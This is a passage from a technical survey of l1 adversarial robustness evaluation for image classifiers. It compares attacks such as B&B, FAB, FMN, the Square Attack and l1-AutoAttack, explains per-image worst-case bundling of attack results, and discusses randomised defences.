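*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) describes the B&B attack, named after Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge. The attack starts from an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original, however far apart the two images are. A binary search of up to ten steps between them finds a point on the decision boundary, and the attack then moves along the boundary towards the original. At each step it computes the gradient of the margin, which gives the local direction of the boundary, and solves a small optimisation problem to find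 the move that brings the image closest to the original in l1. The result must be a valid image and lie on the boundary as the gradient predicts it, and the move must be short enough for that prediction to hold.

Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are most likely reliable near the decision boundary, and that an attack that stays there is less affected by gradient masking. They tested this on defended MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, tuning the settings of every attack. EAD's median l1 distance was 5.1 times B&B's on an adversarially trained MNIST model and 2.5 times on a CIFAR-10 one. On an MNIST model defended with distillation, the ratio was only 1.1.

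B&B needs a misclassified image to start from, and for a while this requirement made the attack look much worse than it is. Brendel and colleagues started from the nearest image in the dataset with a different predicted label. Rony and colleagues used the official software and reported that it kept crashing and that its median distances were worse than FAB's when it did run, so they dropped it from their comparison. Croce and Hein explain that the software crashes because it draws random noise until the classifier gives a different label, which fails on some models. They instead started the attack from images in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and B&B became the strongest of the older attacks on most of their models.

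The fast adaptive boundary attack, FAB, comes from Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. It approaches the boundary from the original image and repeats four operations:

1. For every wrong class k, approximate f_k − f_y by a linear function at the current image. The points where this function is zero form a plane, which stands in for the boundary with class k.
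2. Pick the class with the nearest plane. Leaving the pixel range aside, the l1 distance to a plane is the gap between the two scores divided by the largest absolute entry in the gradient of f_k − f_y. A gap of 2 and a largest entry of 4 give a distance of 0.5.
3. Project both the current image and the original onto this plane, within the pixel range. Move to a point between the two projections, and slightly past the plane.
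4. If the classifier mislabels the new image, go a tenth of the way back to the original and continue from there.

Projecting the original image in step 3 keeps the search from drifting away from it. DeepFool, an older attack, projects only the current image. It finds the boundary quickly, but often at a point further from the original than necessary. FAB has no step size because the planes determine how far it moves.

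The method depends on how well a plane approximates the decision boundary. It also needs the gradient of every class score at every iteration, which is practical with ten classes but not with ImageNet's 1,000. For such datasets, Croce and Hein use a targeted version that considers only the boundary with one chosen class, starting with the second most likely and trying others on restarts. A run can then fail because the chosen class was a poor target.

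FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack by Pintor and colleagues, is closer to PGD. It takes gradient steps and projects onto an l1 ball whose radius shrinks when the current image is misclassified and grows when it isn't. The image therefore moves back and forth across the decision boundary while the radius settles. FMN extends DDN, an earlier l2 attack, to other norms. DDN separates the direction of the change from its size in a similar way.

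Rony and colleagues compared four of these attacks on three CIFAR-10 models and three ImageNet models. In each set, one model was trained normally and the other two were trained adversarially against l2 or l∞ changes. The table gives geometric means over the three models in each set. "Success" is the share of images for which the attack found any adversarial example, however large the change to the image.

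| Attack | Iterations | Queries per CIFAR-10 image | CIFAR-10 success (%) | CIFAR-10 median l1 | ImageNet success (%) | ImageNet median l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 9 × 100 | 862 | 100 | 6.11 | 100 | 13.87 |
| EAD | 9 × 1,000 | 6,430 | 100 | 5.44 | 100 | 12.83 |
| FAB | 100 | 1,201 | 96.58 | 4.26 | 88.82 | 10.72 |
| FAB | 1,000 | 12,001 | 99.00 | 3.78 | 89.07 | 8.88 |
| FMN | 100 | 200 | 99.90 | 3.64 | 94.33 | 8.43 |
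| FMN | 1,000 | 2,000 | 99.83 | 3.54 | 93.93 | 7.58 |
| ALMA | 100 | 200 | 100 | 4.31 | 100 | 19.79 |
| ALMA | 1,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 3.69 | 100 | 12.10 |

FMN found the smallest changes with the least computation, but it found no adversarial example for about 6% of the ImageNet images, even with ten times as many iterations. On four MNIST models, its success rate at 100 iterations averaged only 69.87%. ALMA nearly always found an adversarial example, but the changes were large when it ran for few iterations. On ImageNet, its median change at 100 iterations was more than twice FMN's. An attack fails at radius ε whether it finds no adversarial example or only one that requires a change larger than ε.

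### Searching without gradients

The Pointwise Attack needs the least information of these attacks. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), a software library of attacks, classes it as decision-based, meaning that it uses only the predicted label, not gradients or scores. The attack starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier gets wrong and tries resetting the altered values to their originals, one at a time. It keeps each reset that leaves the label wrong and stops when no further reset is possible.

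The Pointwise Attack minimises the number of altered values (the l0 norm), not the sum of the changes. A budget of ε = 12 allows twelve values to change by 1 each or 100 values to change by 0.1 each, but an l0 attack selects the twelve even if the classifier is far more sensitive to the hundred. The attack also tests values one at a time, which takes too long on large images, so Croce and Hein left it out of their ImageNet experiments.

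The Square Attack reads the classifier's scores and uses random search. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed it for l2 and l∞, and Croce and Hein adapted the l2 version to l1. At each iteration the l1 version does the following:

1. It places two square windows at random positions in the image.
2. It erases the current change in one window and transfers the freed budget, plus a share of any budget not yet in use, to the other. There it adds a fixed pattern with a random sign in each colour channel.
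3. It multiplies the whole change by 3 and projects the result exactly onto the allowed set S.
4. It keeps the new image if the margin has fallen, and otherwise returns to the previous one.

The windows get smaller as the run goes on. In l1-AutoAttack, a run has 5,000 queries.

Step 3 enlarges the change and then projects it back because the original procedure, which creates a change on the surface of the ball and then clips it to the pixel range, worked poorly in l1. Tripling and projecting makes the change sparser. Suppose three pixel values start at 0, ε = 1, and the current change is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Tripling gives (1.5, 0.9, 0.6). The exact projection subtracts λ = 0.7 from each and sets the negative result to zero, which leaves (0.8, 0.2, 0). The total is still 1, but the first pixel's share has risen from 0.5 to 0.8 and the third pixel's has fallen to 0.

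The third black-box method in the comparison, l1-ZO-ADMM by Zhao and colleagues, is a minimum-norm attack. Croce and Hein adapted it from the l2 code because no l1 code was available. With 5,000 queries it usually found adversarial examples but could not bring their l1 norm below 12. On an l2-trained model by Engstrom and colleagues, it reduced accuracy from 91.5% to 89.8%, while the Pointwise Attack reduced it to 71.7% and the Square Attack to 52.7%. On all 12 models, l1-ZO-ADMM was the weakest of the three attacks and the Square Attack was the strongest.

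### Twelve models at two budgets

Croce and Hein ran the attacks on the same 12 CIFAR-10 models they had used when varying SLIDE's number of coordinates, again with 1,000 test images and ε = 12. At the low budget, each white-box attack had 100 iterations, except EAD, which kept its nine rounds of 100. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent, with the lowest figure for each model in bold.

| Model | Clean | l1-APGD | B&B | SLIDE | EAD | ALMA | FAB | Square | Pointwise |
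|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | 87.1 | **61.3** | 62.4 | 66.6 | 64.6 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 71.8 | 79.7 |
| Madaan | 82.0 | **54.7** | 55.2 | 56.1 | 55.3 | 58.1 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 73.1 |
| Maini, "AVG" | 84.6 | **50.4** | 52.1 | 53.8 | 51.8 | 54.2 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 77.4 |
| Maini, "MSD" | 82.1 | **49.7** | 50.7 | 53.2 | 51.6 | 55.4 | 54.6 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| Augustin | 91.1 | **37.1** | 42.1 | 48.8 | 48.9 | 50.7 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 73.2 |
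| Engstrom (l2) | 91.5 | **30.2** | 36.8 | 35.1 | 40.3 | 46.4 | 39.9 | 52.7 | 71.7 |
| Rice | 89.1 | **27.1** | 35.2 | 32.3 | 37.7 | 45.2 | 37.0 | 50.3 | 70.5 |
| Xiao | 79.4 | 41.4 | 72.6 | 33.3 | 44.9 | 74.5 | 78.9 | **20.2** | 36.2 |
| Kim | 81.9 | **18.9** | 23.8 | 25.1 | 26.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 36.0 | 54.9 |
| Carmon | 90.3 | **13.1** | 18.7 | 19.7 | 25.1 | 18.4 | 31.1 | 34.5 | 60.8 |
| Xu and Yang | 83.8 | **10.9** | 14.7 | 18.2 | 20.1 | 24.0 | 27.8 | 32.0 | 57.0 |
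| Engstrom (l∞) | 88.7 | **8.0** | 12.2 | 14.2 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 20.9 | 28.0 | 57.6 |

l1-APGD gives the lowest figure on every model except Xiao's, by between 0.5 and 5.3 points. The runner-up on those 11 models is B&B seven times, SLIDE twice, and EAD and ALMA once each. An evaluator with 100 iterations and no access to l1-APGD would therefore have had no single safe choice among the older attacks.

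At the high budget, SLIDE and B&B had ten restarts of 100 iterations. EAD and ALMA do not offer restarts, so they had ten times as many iterations. The next table compares all four with l1-AutoAttack (AA). AA's figure is only an upper bound on robustness, so an attack with a higher figure overstates robustness by at least the difference.

| Model | EAD | ALMA | SLIDE | B&B | AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
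| Croce and Hein | 63.3 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| Madaan | 54.5 | 54.3 | 55.1 | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| Maini, "AVG" | 50.0 | 49.7 | 52.3 | 49.0 | 46.8 |
| Maini, "MSD" | 50.1 | 49.8 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 46.5 |
| Augustin | 46.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| Engstrom (l2) | 36.4 | 34.7 | 30.6 | 27.5 | 26.9 |
| Rice | 33.9 | 32.4 | 28.1 | 24.2 | 24.0 |
| Xiao | 34.4 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 59.3 | 16.9 |
| Kim | 24.4 | 22.9 | 19.9 | 15.7 | 15.1 |
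| Carmon | 26.2 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| Xu and Yang | 18.1 | 14.5 | 13.9 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Engstrom (l∞) | 12.5 | 10.0 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| **Mean** | 37.5 | 38.4 | 33.7 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| **Largest excess over AA** | 17.9 | 58.1 | 10.5 | 42.4 | |

Each of the four attacks overstates robustness by more than 10 points on at least one model. The Pointwise Attack overstates it by at least 19 points on all 12 models, and by 52.7 on Engstrom's l∞-trained model. Masked gradients account for only part of this. Without Xiao's model, B&B's robustness estimates are never more than 2.2 points above AA's, but EAD's are still up to 17.9 points above (on Carmon's model), ALMA's up to 11.9 and SLIDE's up to 10.5 (both on Augustin's).

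Restarts helped B&B a great deal, lowering its figure for Rice's model from 35.2% to 24.2%. Croce and Hein report that ten restarts of 100 iterations worked much better than the default single run of 1,000. Longer runs helped less reliably. EAD's figure for Carmon's model rose from 25.1% to 26.2% with ten times the iterations, and ALMA's for Xiao's model rose from 74.5% to 75.0%. This can happen because a longer run is not a continuation of the shorter one. In a longer run, for example, ALMA smooths its weight more heavily and decays its step size over a longer period. An evaluator who does the longer run should therefore still keep the successes of the shorter one.

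The ranking also changes with the dataset. An l∞-trained ImageNet model had 61.9% clean accuracy. At ε = 60 with 100 iterations, its accuracy fell to 6.3% under l1-APGD, 9.5% under B&B, 26.6% under ALMA and 34.6% under FAB. With 1,000 iterations, ALMA still left 17.1% accuracy, compared with 4.4% for AA, although Croce and Hein report no masking on this model. On the l2-trained ImageNet model, B&B with restarts was slightly stronger than AA, leaving 40.3% accuracy compared with 40.5%.

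### The k-winners-take-all model

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng's 2020 defence changes the activation function, the rule that each layer of a network applies to its units' outputs. The usual rule, ReLU, replaces negative outputs with zero. Theirs keeps the k largest outputs in a layer and replaces the rest with zero.

A layer with two units and k = 1 shows how this affects gradients. If the outputs are 3.00 and 2.99, the next layer receives (3.00, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the second output to 3.01, the next layer receives (0, 3.01) instead, and the network's scores jump. Just before the jump, the gradient has no term for the second unit, because a small enough change to that unit's output has no effect. A real network has many units in many layers, and the set of winners changes repeatedly along any path through the image space. The gradient is accurate only up to the next change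 of winners, and a step large enough to be useful to an attack goes far beyond that.

At the low budget, this causes some attacks to miss most of the adversarial examples. The model labels 794 of the 1,000 test images correctly. FAB found an adversarial example within the radius for 5 of them, ALMA for 49, B&B for 68 and the Square Attack for 592. The Square Attack never computes a gradient, so it can use a jump in the scores just as easily as a smooth decline.

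FAB's failure is surprising because Croce and Hein had presented resistance to gradient masking as one of its main strengths. Their evidence was sound but concerned a different kind of masking. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues at an l∞ radius of 8/255, where PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 90.2% robust accuracy. The network's scores were so large that the gradient of the loss rounded to zero. Dividing all the scores by a million, which changes no predicted label, let PGD reduce robust accuracy to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling, because it uses only the gradient's direction and the ratio of the score gap to the gradient's size. In the k-winners-take-all network, the gradient's direction is uninformative, so FAB projects onto planes that don't match the decision boundary. Nine restarts, each aimed at a different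 class, lowered robust accuracy under FAB only from 78.9% to 78.6%.

FAB's earlier l1 results gave no sign of this. In 30 combinations of model and radius on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein found that FAB with 100 restarts was never more than 1.6 points above the best attack, while EAD was up to 58.4 points above it. But the results covered only six models, all trained either ordinarily or with standard adversarial training, so they were weak evidence about a network with a different activation function.

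B&B suffers for a related reason. It relies on gradients near the boundary, which assumes that the boundary is locally close to a plane, and the constant switching of winners breaks it up. SLIDE and EAD did better than FAB, ALMA and B&B on this model, leaving 33.3% and 44.9% at the low budget. SLIDE may do better because it makes large, crude moves and does not depend on fine adjustments near the boundary. This fits the earlier experiment, in which SLIDE did best on Xiao's model when it changed only about 3 coordinates per step, moving each by roughly the full pixel range. The effect of restarts also fits, since ten of them lowered SLIDE's figure to 22.5%, close to the Square Attack's 20.2%.

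The Square Attack is much weaker than the gradient attacks on models with usable gradients. It leaves robust accuracy 10.9 to 26.3 points higher than AA does on 11 of the 12 models, but only 3.3 points higher on Xiao's. The Pointwise Attack also comes closest to AA on Xiao's model. Black-box attacks are therefore very useful as an additional test, but poor as the only one.

### Running time and average rankings

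The number of queries does not fully describe the cost of these attacks. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18, a small standard network, Croce and Hein measured these times for the low budget:

| Attack | Seconds |
|---|---|
| ALMA, SLIDE | about 25 |
| l1-APGD | 27 |
| FAB | 32 |
| EAD | 105 |
| B&B | 149 |

EAD takes longer because of its nine rounds. B&B uses only ten more forward passes than l1-APGD but takes more than five times as long, and on ImageNet about 14 times as long (3,612 seconds against 254). Brendel and colleagues wrote that the optimisation problem in each step adds little to the running time compared with PGD. These measurements do not support that claim, although Croce and Hein caution that running times depend on the implementation.

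AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, ranks individual attacks. As Scionis and colleagues describe it, the benchmark gives every attack the same number of queries, measures how close each comes to the best result of the whole pool on each model, and averages over the models. This identifies the attack that is best on average, but an evaluator should not rely on that attack alone, because it can still fail badly on a single model. In the 2021 figures for the high budget, B&B has a lower mean robust accuracy than SLIDE (32.7% against 33.7%) and would rank above it, but its worst error is four times as large. An evaluator who ran only B&B on Xiao's model would have reported a robust accuracy of 59.3%, when the true value is at most 16.9%.

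Scionis and colleagues make the related objection that AttackBench assesses each attack in isolation. Two attacks with mediocre averages may succeed on different images, so taking the better result for each image can give a tighter bound than the top-ranked attack alone.

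## Taking the worst case image by image

An evaluator who runs several attacks on the same model needs a rule for combining the results. For each attack a and image i, let r_a(i) be 1 if the classifier labels the image correctly and the attack fails, and 0 otherwise. These values form a grid with one row per image and one column per attack. In *New CleverHans Feature*, a technical report on the CleverHans software library of attacks, Goodfellow (2018) compares three ways to summarise such a grid. He states them as error rates, which are one minus robust accuracy.

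### Three reporting formats

Many papers print a list with one figure per attack,

$$R_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_a(i) \quad \text{for each attack } a.$$

Goodfellow gives the made-up example of a model with a 1% error rate without an attack and error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. The model seems to do well against the first two attacks, but an attacker would use the third.

Averaging the list is worse. The mean error rate in this example is 37.7%, and adding two more attacks that each cause 3% errors would lower it to 23.8%, making the model look more robust because the evaluator had added weak attacks. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) objects that DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, scored each defence by an average over attacks when it should have used the most effective one.

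The second format reports only the largest error rate in the list. In terms of robust accuracy, this is

$$\min_a R_a,$$

or 1% in the example. It corresponds to an attacker who tries every attack on the whole dataset and then uses the best one on all images.

The third format is attack bundling, Goodfellow's name for the pointwise worst case. Here the attacker can choose a different attack for each image. For a set of attacks 𝒜, the robust accuracy is

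$$R_{\mathcal{A}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} r_a(i).$$

The last two formulas differ only in whether the minimum comes after the averaging or before it, but this can change the result a great deal. Goodfellow illustrates the difference with two images and two attacks, where 1 now stands for an error:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Bundled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
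| Image 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Error rate | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The largest error rate in the list is 50%, although the attacker can break both images.

His limiting case extends this to n images and n attacks, where attack i breaks image i and no other. Every attack has an error rate of 1/n, while the bundled rate is 1. With 1,000 images, each attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 99.9% for a model whose true robust accuracy is zero. A gap this large requires a very large number of attacks, because the bundled error rate is at most the sum of the separate rates. With five attacks, it is at most five times the largest.

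Before the idea had a name, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) advised evaluators in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* to run many attacks and report "the mean over the best attack per image". Goodfellow credits them and adds that choosing the strongest attack for each case is common practice in computer security.

### How much it matters in practice

In the checklist of their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues also recommend reporting the mean over images of the minimum over attacks, which is the formula for R_𝒜. They call this strictly more useful than reporting each attack separately. One reason is that one defence can be ahead under attack X and the other under attack Y, which leaves the comparison undecided. A single figure per defence avoids this, although the defence with the higher figure may only have faced weaker attacks.

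However, the guide lists this item among its "special-case pitfalls" rather than the severe flaws that can invalidate an evaluation. It also notes that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-image worst case.

For each of their 12 CIFAR-10 models, Croce and Hein computed the pointwise worst case over all l1 runs of EAD, ALMA, SLIDE, B&B and the Pointwise Attack. The resulting robust accuracy was between 0.1 and 2.3 percentage points lower than under the best of the five attacks. The largest difference was on Xiao's model, where robust accuracy was 22.5% under SLIDE alone and 20.2% under all five. On Carmon's model, it fell from 10.4% under B&B to 8.5% under all five, so the other attacks broke almost a fifth of the images that B&B had failed to break.

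The best single attack was B&B on 11 models and SLIDE on Xiao's, where B&B did badly. Running several attacks therefore provided most of the protection against a badly wrong figure. Taking the minimum for each image lowered the figures a little further and requires no extra computation once the attacks have run.

### Why the result is still an upper bound

If an image is truly robust at radius ε, every attack fails on it. All its entries in the grid are 1, and so is their minimum. The pointwise worst case therefore counts every robust image as robust. The minimum for an image is also never larger than the entry for any one attack, so averaging over images gives

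$$R(\varepsilon) \le R_{\mathcal{A}}(\varepsilon) \le \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} R_a(\varepsilon).$$

The first inequality is an equality if, for every image that is not robust, at least one attack in the set succeeds. The second is an equality if a single attack breaks every image that any of the others breaks.

Adding an attack b to the set can turn a minimum of 1 into 0 but never the reverse, so

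$$R_{\mathcal{A} \cup \{b\}} \le R_{\mathcal{A}}.$$

A weak attack may waste computation, but it can't make the model look more robust, as it can with an average.

These results depend on every recorded success being genuine. If a bug lets one attack exceed the l1 budget, the pointwise worst case includes all of its false successes, whereas an average over attacks would dilute them. The evaluator should therefore save each successful image and use the same code for every attack to check the image's pixel range, l1 distance from the original and predicted label.

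Restarts are a special case in which the set consists of several runs of one attack. Croce and Hein combined the ten restarts of SLIDE and B&B this way. Goodfellow points out that even a search over n random points amounts to bundling n attacks. Runs of a targeted attack, each aiming for a different wrong class, can be combined too. Carlini and colleagues note that trying every wrong class can work better than one untargeted run, since raising another class's score is not quite the same as lowering the correct one's. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this gives nine runs to combine.

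For minimum-norm attacks, the evaluator keeps the smallest distance that any attack found for each image, counting a failed attack as an infinite distance. One set of runs is then enough to compute the combined curve at every radius.

### Bounds from separately published figures

Papers usually publish only the column averages, and these do not determine the pointwise worst case. They do limit it. Let C be the clean accuracy, and let A and B be the robust accuracies under two attacks or two ensembles, measured on the same images at the same radius. The first breaks a share C − A of the images and the second a share C − B. Together they break at least the larger of these shares and at most their sum. The share of images that survive both therefore satisfies

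$$\max(0,\ A + B - C) \ \le\ R_{A,B} \ \le\ \min(A, B).$$

The CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein trained against l1 changes correctly classifies 871 of 1,000 images, so C is 87.1%. Of those 871 images, l1-AutoAttack breaks 268, which leaves a robust accuracy of 60.3%. The pointwise worst case over the five other attacks breaks 274, which leaves 59.7%. If no image is in both groups, all six attacks together break 542 images and leave 329. If all 268 are among the 274, they leave 597. The combined robust accuracy is therefore between 32.9% and 59.7%.

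Leaving out the clean accuracy would give a lower limit of A + B − 100%, or 20.0%. This is too low because it double-counts the 129 images that the model misclassifies even without an attack.

Either extreme could produce the three totals, so they can't narrow the range further. If the two sets succeeded independently on the correctly classified images, the combined figure would be about 41.3%. But most attacks easily break images near the decision boundary, so their successes tend to overlap. On this model, B&B alone reduced accuracy to 59.9%, and the other four attacks broke only two of the images it had missed. A combined figure in the high fifties is therefore much more likely than one in the thirties, although the published totals don't prove it.

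For more than two attacks, the lower limit is C minus the sum of the shares C − R_a over all attacks, or zero if that is negative. The upper limit is still the smallest R_a.

The range for a combined result can be narrow and still lie far above the model's true robust accuracy. On Xiao's model at the low budget, the separate results for FAB and ALMA put their combined figure between 74.0% and 74.5%, but the true robust accuracy is at most 16.9%. The lower limit of 74.0% applies only to what these two attacks would measure together.

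Researchers could remove this uncertainty by publishing the grid, which would let anyone combine the results exactly or add a new attack. With 1,000 images and ten attacks, the grid has only 10,000 entries, each 0 or 1.

### When another attack helps

Adding attack b to a set 𝒜 lowers robust accuracy by the share of images that b breaks and 𝒜 does not. Robust accuracy under b alone does not determine this share. Suppose a set of attacks breaks 60 of 100 images. An attack that breaks 55 of the same 60 adds nothing, while an attack that breaks only ten images lowers robust accuracy by eight percentage points if eight of the ten are new. An attack's contribution can shrink but never grow as the set gets larger, because the other attacks may already break some of the images it would have added.

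Carlini and colleagues advise against running several nearly identical attacks, such as PGD and the basic iterative method, which differ only in PGD's random first step. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* lists lack of diversity among attacks as one cause of poor evaluations, since most papers relied on PGD or weaker versions of it.

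In an MNIST example with an l∞ radius of 0.3, Goodfellow bundled a 40-step PGD attack, a 1,000-step PGD attack and an attack that adds uniform random noise. Across a range of confidence thresholds, the bundle was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone. Using several restarts of each attack made the bundle stronger.

The grid can also reveal gradient masking. According to Carlini and colleagues, a gradient-free attack should succeed on very few images where the gradient-based attacks fail. On Xiao's model, the Square Attack succeeded on at least 587 images where FAB failed. Goodfellow also accepts separate figures as a test for masking, but considers them a distraction when a paper argues that a defence is strong.

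### Stopping at the first success

At a fixed radius, an image counts as non-robust if any attack succeeds on it. An evaluator who needs only the combined figure can therefore run the attacks in sequence and give each one only the images on which all earlier attacks failed.

Take Engstrom's l∞-trained model, which classifies 887 of the 1,000 test images correctly. l1-APGD with 100 iterations uses 200 queries per image, one forward and one backward pass per iteration, and leaves 80 images. The Square Attack uses up to 5,000 queries per image. If each attack uses its full budget on every image that it receives, the total numbers of queries are:

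| Procedure | Queries |
|---|---|
| Both attacks on all 887 images | 4,612,400 |
| l1-APGD first, then the Square Attack on the 80 survivors | 577,400 |
| Square Attack first, then l1-APGD on its 280 survivors | 4,491,000 |

The order of the attacks does not affect which images survive both, apart from chance in the random search, but it greatly affects the total compute. A strong attack that needs little compute should go first. The saving is smaller on a more robust model. On the model that Croce and Hein trained against l1 changes, l1-APGD leaves 613 of 871 images for the second attack, so running it first reduces the total compute by only about 28%.

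Stopping early leaves gaps in the grid. In the procedure above that uses the least computation, the evaluator knows how the Square Attack does on the 80 images that l1-APGD failed to break, but not on the other 807. The evaluator therefore can't report a separate figure for the Square Attack or fully compare the two attacks. Stopping early also doesn't work for finding the smallest change that breaks each image, because a later attack may find a smaller one.

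### Randomised models

The argument so far assumes that a classifier always gives the same label to the same image. Some defences add random noise to the input or switch off random parts of the network, so the model may mislabel an image once and label it correctly the next time.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. If the model labels it correctly with probability p each time, independently of earlier attempts, it gets all N attempts right with probability p^N. For p = 0.95 and N = 20, this is about 36%. A bundle of attacks can benefit from chance in the same way. Suppose 20 useless attacks each return an image that the model labels correctly 95% of the time. If the evaluator tests each image once, the bundle will appear to succeed in about 64% of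 cases.

Lucas and colleagues tested how repeated attempts affect randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They used 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image to calculate how often votes of different sizes would be wrong. Accuracy fell as the number of attempts rose, even with the original defence's 100 copies per vote. It stayed constant when they fixed the random seed so that the model used the same noise every time.

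Fixing the seed makes every entry in the grid well defined again, but the resulting figure describes the fixed-seed version of the model, which may behave differently under attack from the original. Lucas and colleagues ran PGD attacks on DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. Measured robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 83% when the defence alternated between two noise patterns, and 67% with a single pattern. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. The 21-point difference between fresh noise and a single pattern is harder to interpret, because fresh noise can also make the attack less effective.

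Another option is to require repeated success. Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image, and counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy still fell to 0%, compared with 32.8% under the strongest attack the defence's designers had tried. Goodfellow suggests choosing the image with the best average result over several calls to the model. The evaluator should then test the chosen image on new random draws, since its earlier result may have been partly luck.

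### Attackers who cannot try everything

Bundling assumes that the attacker can try several attacks and keep the one that works. Goodfellow lists cases where this may not be possible. The attacker may have no access to the model, a service may ban accounts that seem to be testing attacks, or the attacker may receive an image too late to make more than one attempt. Some of these obstacles are easy to get around. An attacker with a copy of the model can test every candidate privately and submit only the successful image. Even without a copy, the attacker can choose the candidate that fools the most substitute models.

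None of this changes l1 robust accuracy, which depends on whether a harmful permitted change exists, not on how long it takes to find. Limiting the number of attempts would create a different threat model, for which the pointwise worst case may be too pessimistic. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on computing power, arguing that a defence doesn't become more robust by making an attack take ten seconds instead of one. Carlini and colleagues similarly see few realistic settings in which an attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

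### The worst case over several norms

The same minimum can combine attacks under different norms. An image then counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly after every change allowed by the l1, l2 or l∞ limit. Writing S₁, S₂ and S∞ for the three sets of permitted images, this robust accuracy is

$$R_{\cup} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x') = y_i \ \text{for every } x' \in S_1(x_i) \cup S_2(x_i) \cup S_\infty(x_i) \,\big].$$

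This is the right quantity for models claimed to be robust to all three kinds of change, such as those by Maini and colleagues. But it can be much lower than l1 robust accuracy. If a model has a true robust accuracy of 60% under l1 and 20% under l∞, its accuracy under the union is at most 20%. Reporting that as the l1 figure would understate l1 robustness by at least 40 points. Successful attacks within the l1 limit can never cause such an understatement.

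An adversarial example counts only if the l1 norm of its perturbation is within the budget, whichever norm the attack was designed for. The Pointwise Attack is an l0 attack, but any misclassified image it finds within the l1 budget counts. An l∞ attack that shifts every value by 8/255 goes far over the l1 budget, so its successes do not count at ε = 12. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to published defences. If a paper claims robustness up to an l2 norm of 1.5, an adversarial example outside that limit may be useful to know about, but it does not refute the claim.

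Averaging robust accuracy over norms does not measure robustness to any one adversary. For Engstrom's l∞-trained model, Scionis and colleagues report robust accuracies of 51.0% under l∞ and 4.7% under l1. The mean is 27.9%, but an attacker free to use either norm would leave at most 4.7%. In an unfinished draft of the DEEPSEC critique, Carlini compares averaging over threat models to forgetting the units in a calculation.

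## What l1-AutoAttack combines

The pointwise worst case is a rule for combining attacks, but it doesn't specify which attacks to run, how long to run them or how to set their parameters. Evaluators who choose differently can get very different results for the same model. AutoAttack fixes these choices in advance.

### The original design

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack for l2 and l∞ in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Guidelines for testing defences already existed, but they found that even papers that tried to follow them could overstate robustness. They blamed the lack of a procedure that works on a new defence without fresh tuning. Their ensemble therefore has no parameters for the user to set, and it treats every model alike. Each gradient-based run has 100 iterations:

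- one run of APGD on the cross-entropy loss
- nine runs of APGD on a second loss, each aimed at a different wrong class
- nine runs of FAB, also aimed at different classes
- one run of the Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

l1-AutoAttack combines attacks that search in different ways. APGD looks for any misclassified image within the radius, FAB looks for the closest one, and the Square Attack uses no gradients. This variety protects against one method failing completely. At an l∞ radius of 8/255, for example, a defence by Chan and colleagues kept 71.4% accuracy under the Square Attack and 58.1% under FAB, but only 2.1% under APGD with the cross-entropy loss.

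The first release used untargeted attacks with restarts. In August 2020, Croce and Hein switched to targeted versions of FAB and of APGD with the second loss. Targeted APGD with this loss gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by as much as 12.5 points.

Croce and Hein then ran the ensemble on 49 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the one exception, the robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than in the original evaluation, which had used a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 iterations. They nevertheless presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences rather than as the strongest possible attack.

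### The l1 version and its budget

For l1, Croce and Hein replaced APGD with multi-ε l1-APGD, the version that starts from a larger ball, and replaced the Square Attack with their l1 adaptation of it. FAB already had an l1 form. The query counts below are upper limits based on Croce and Hein's figures of 200 forward and backward passes per run of l1-APGD and 250 per run of targeted FAB.

| Component | Runs | Length of a run | Queries per image |
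|---|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD, cross-entropy | 5 | 100 iterations | 1,000 |
| l1-APGD, targeted loss | 5 | 100 iterations | 1,000 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 | 100 iterations | 2,250 |
| l1 Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |
| **Total** | | | **9,250** |

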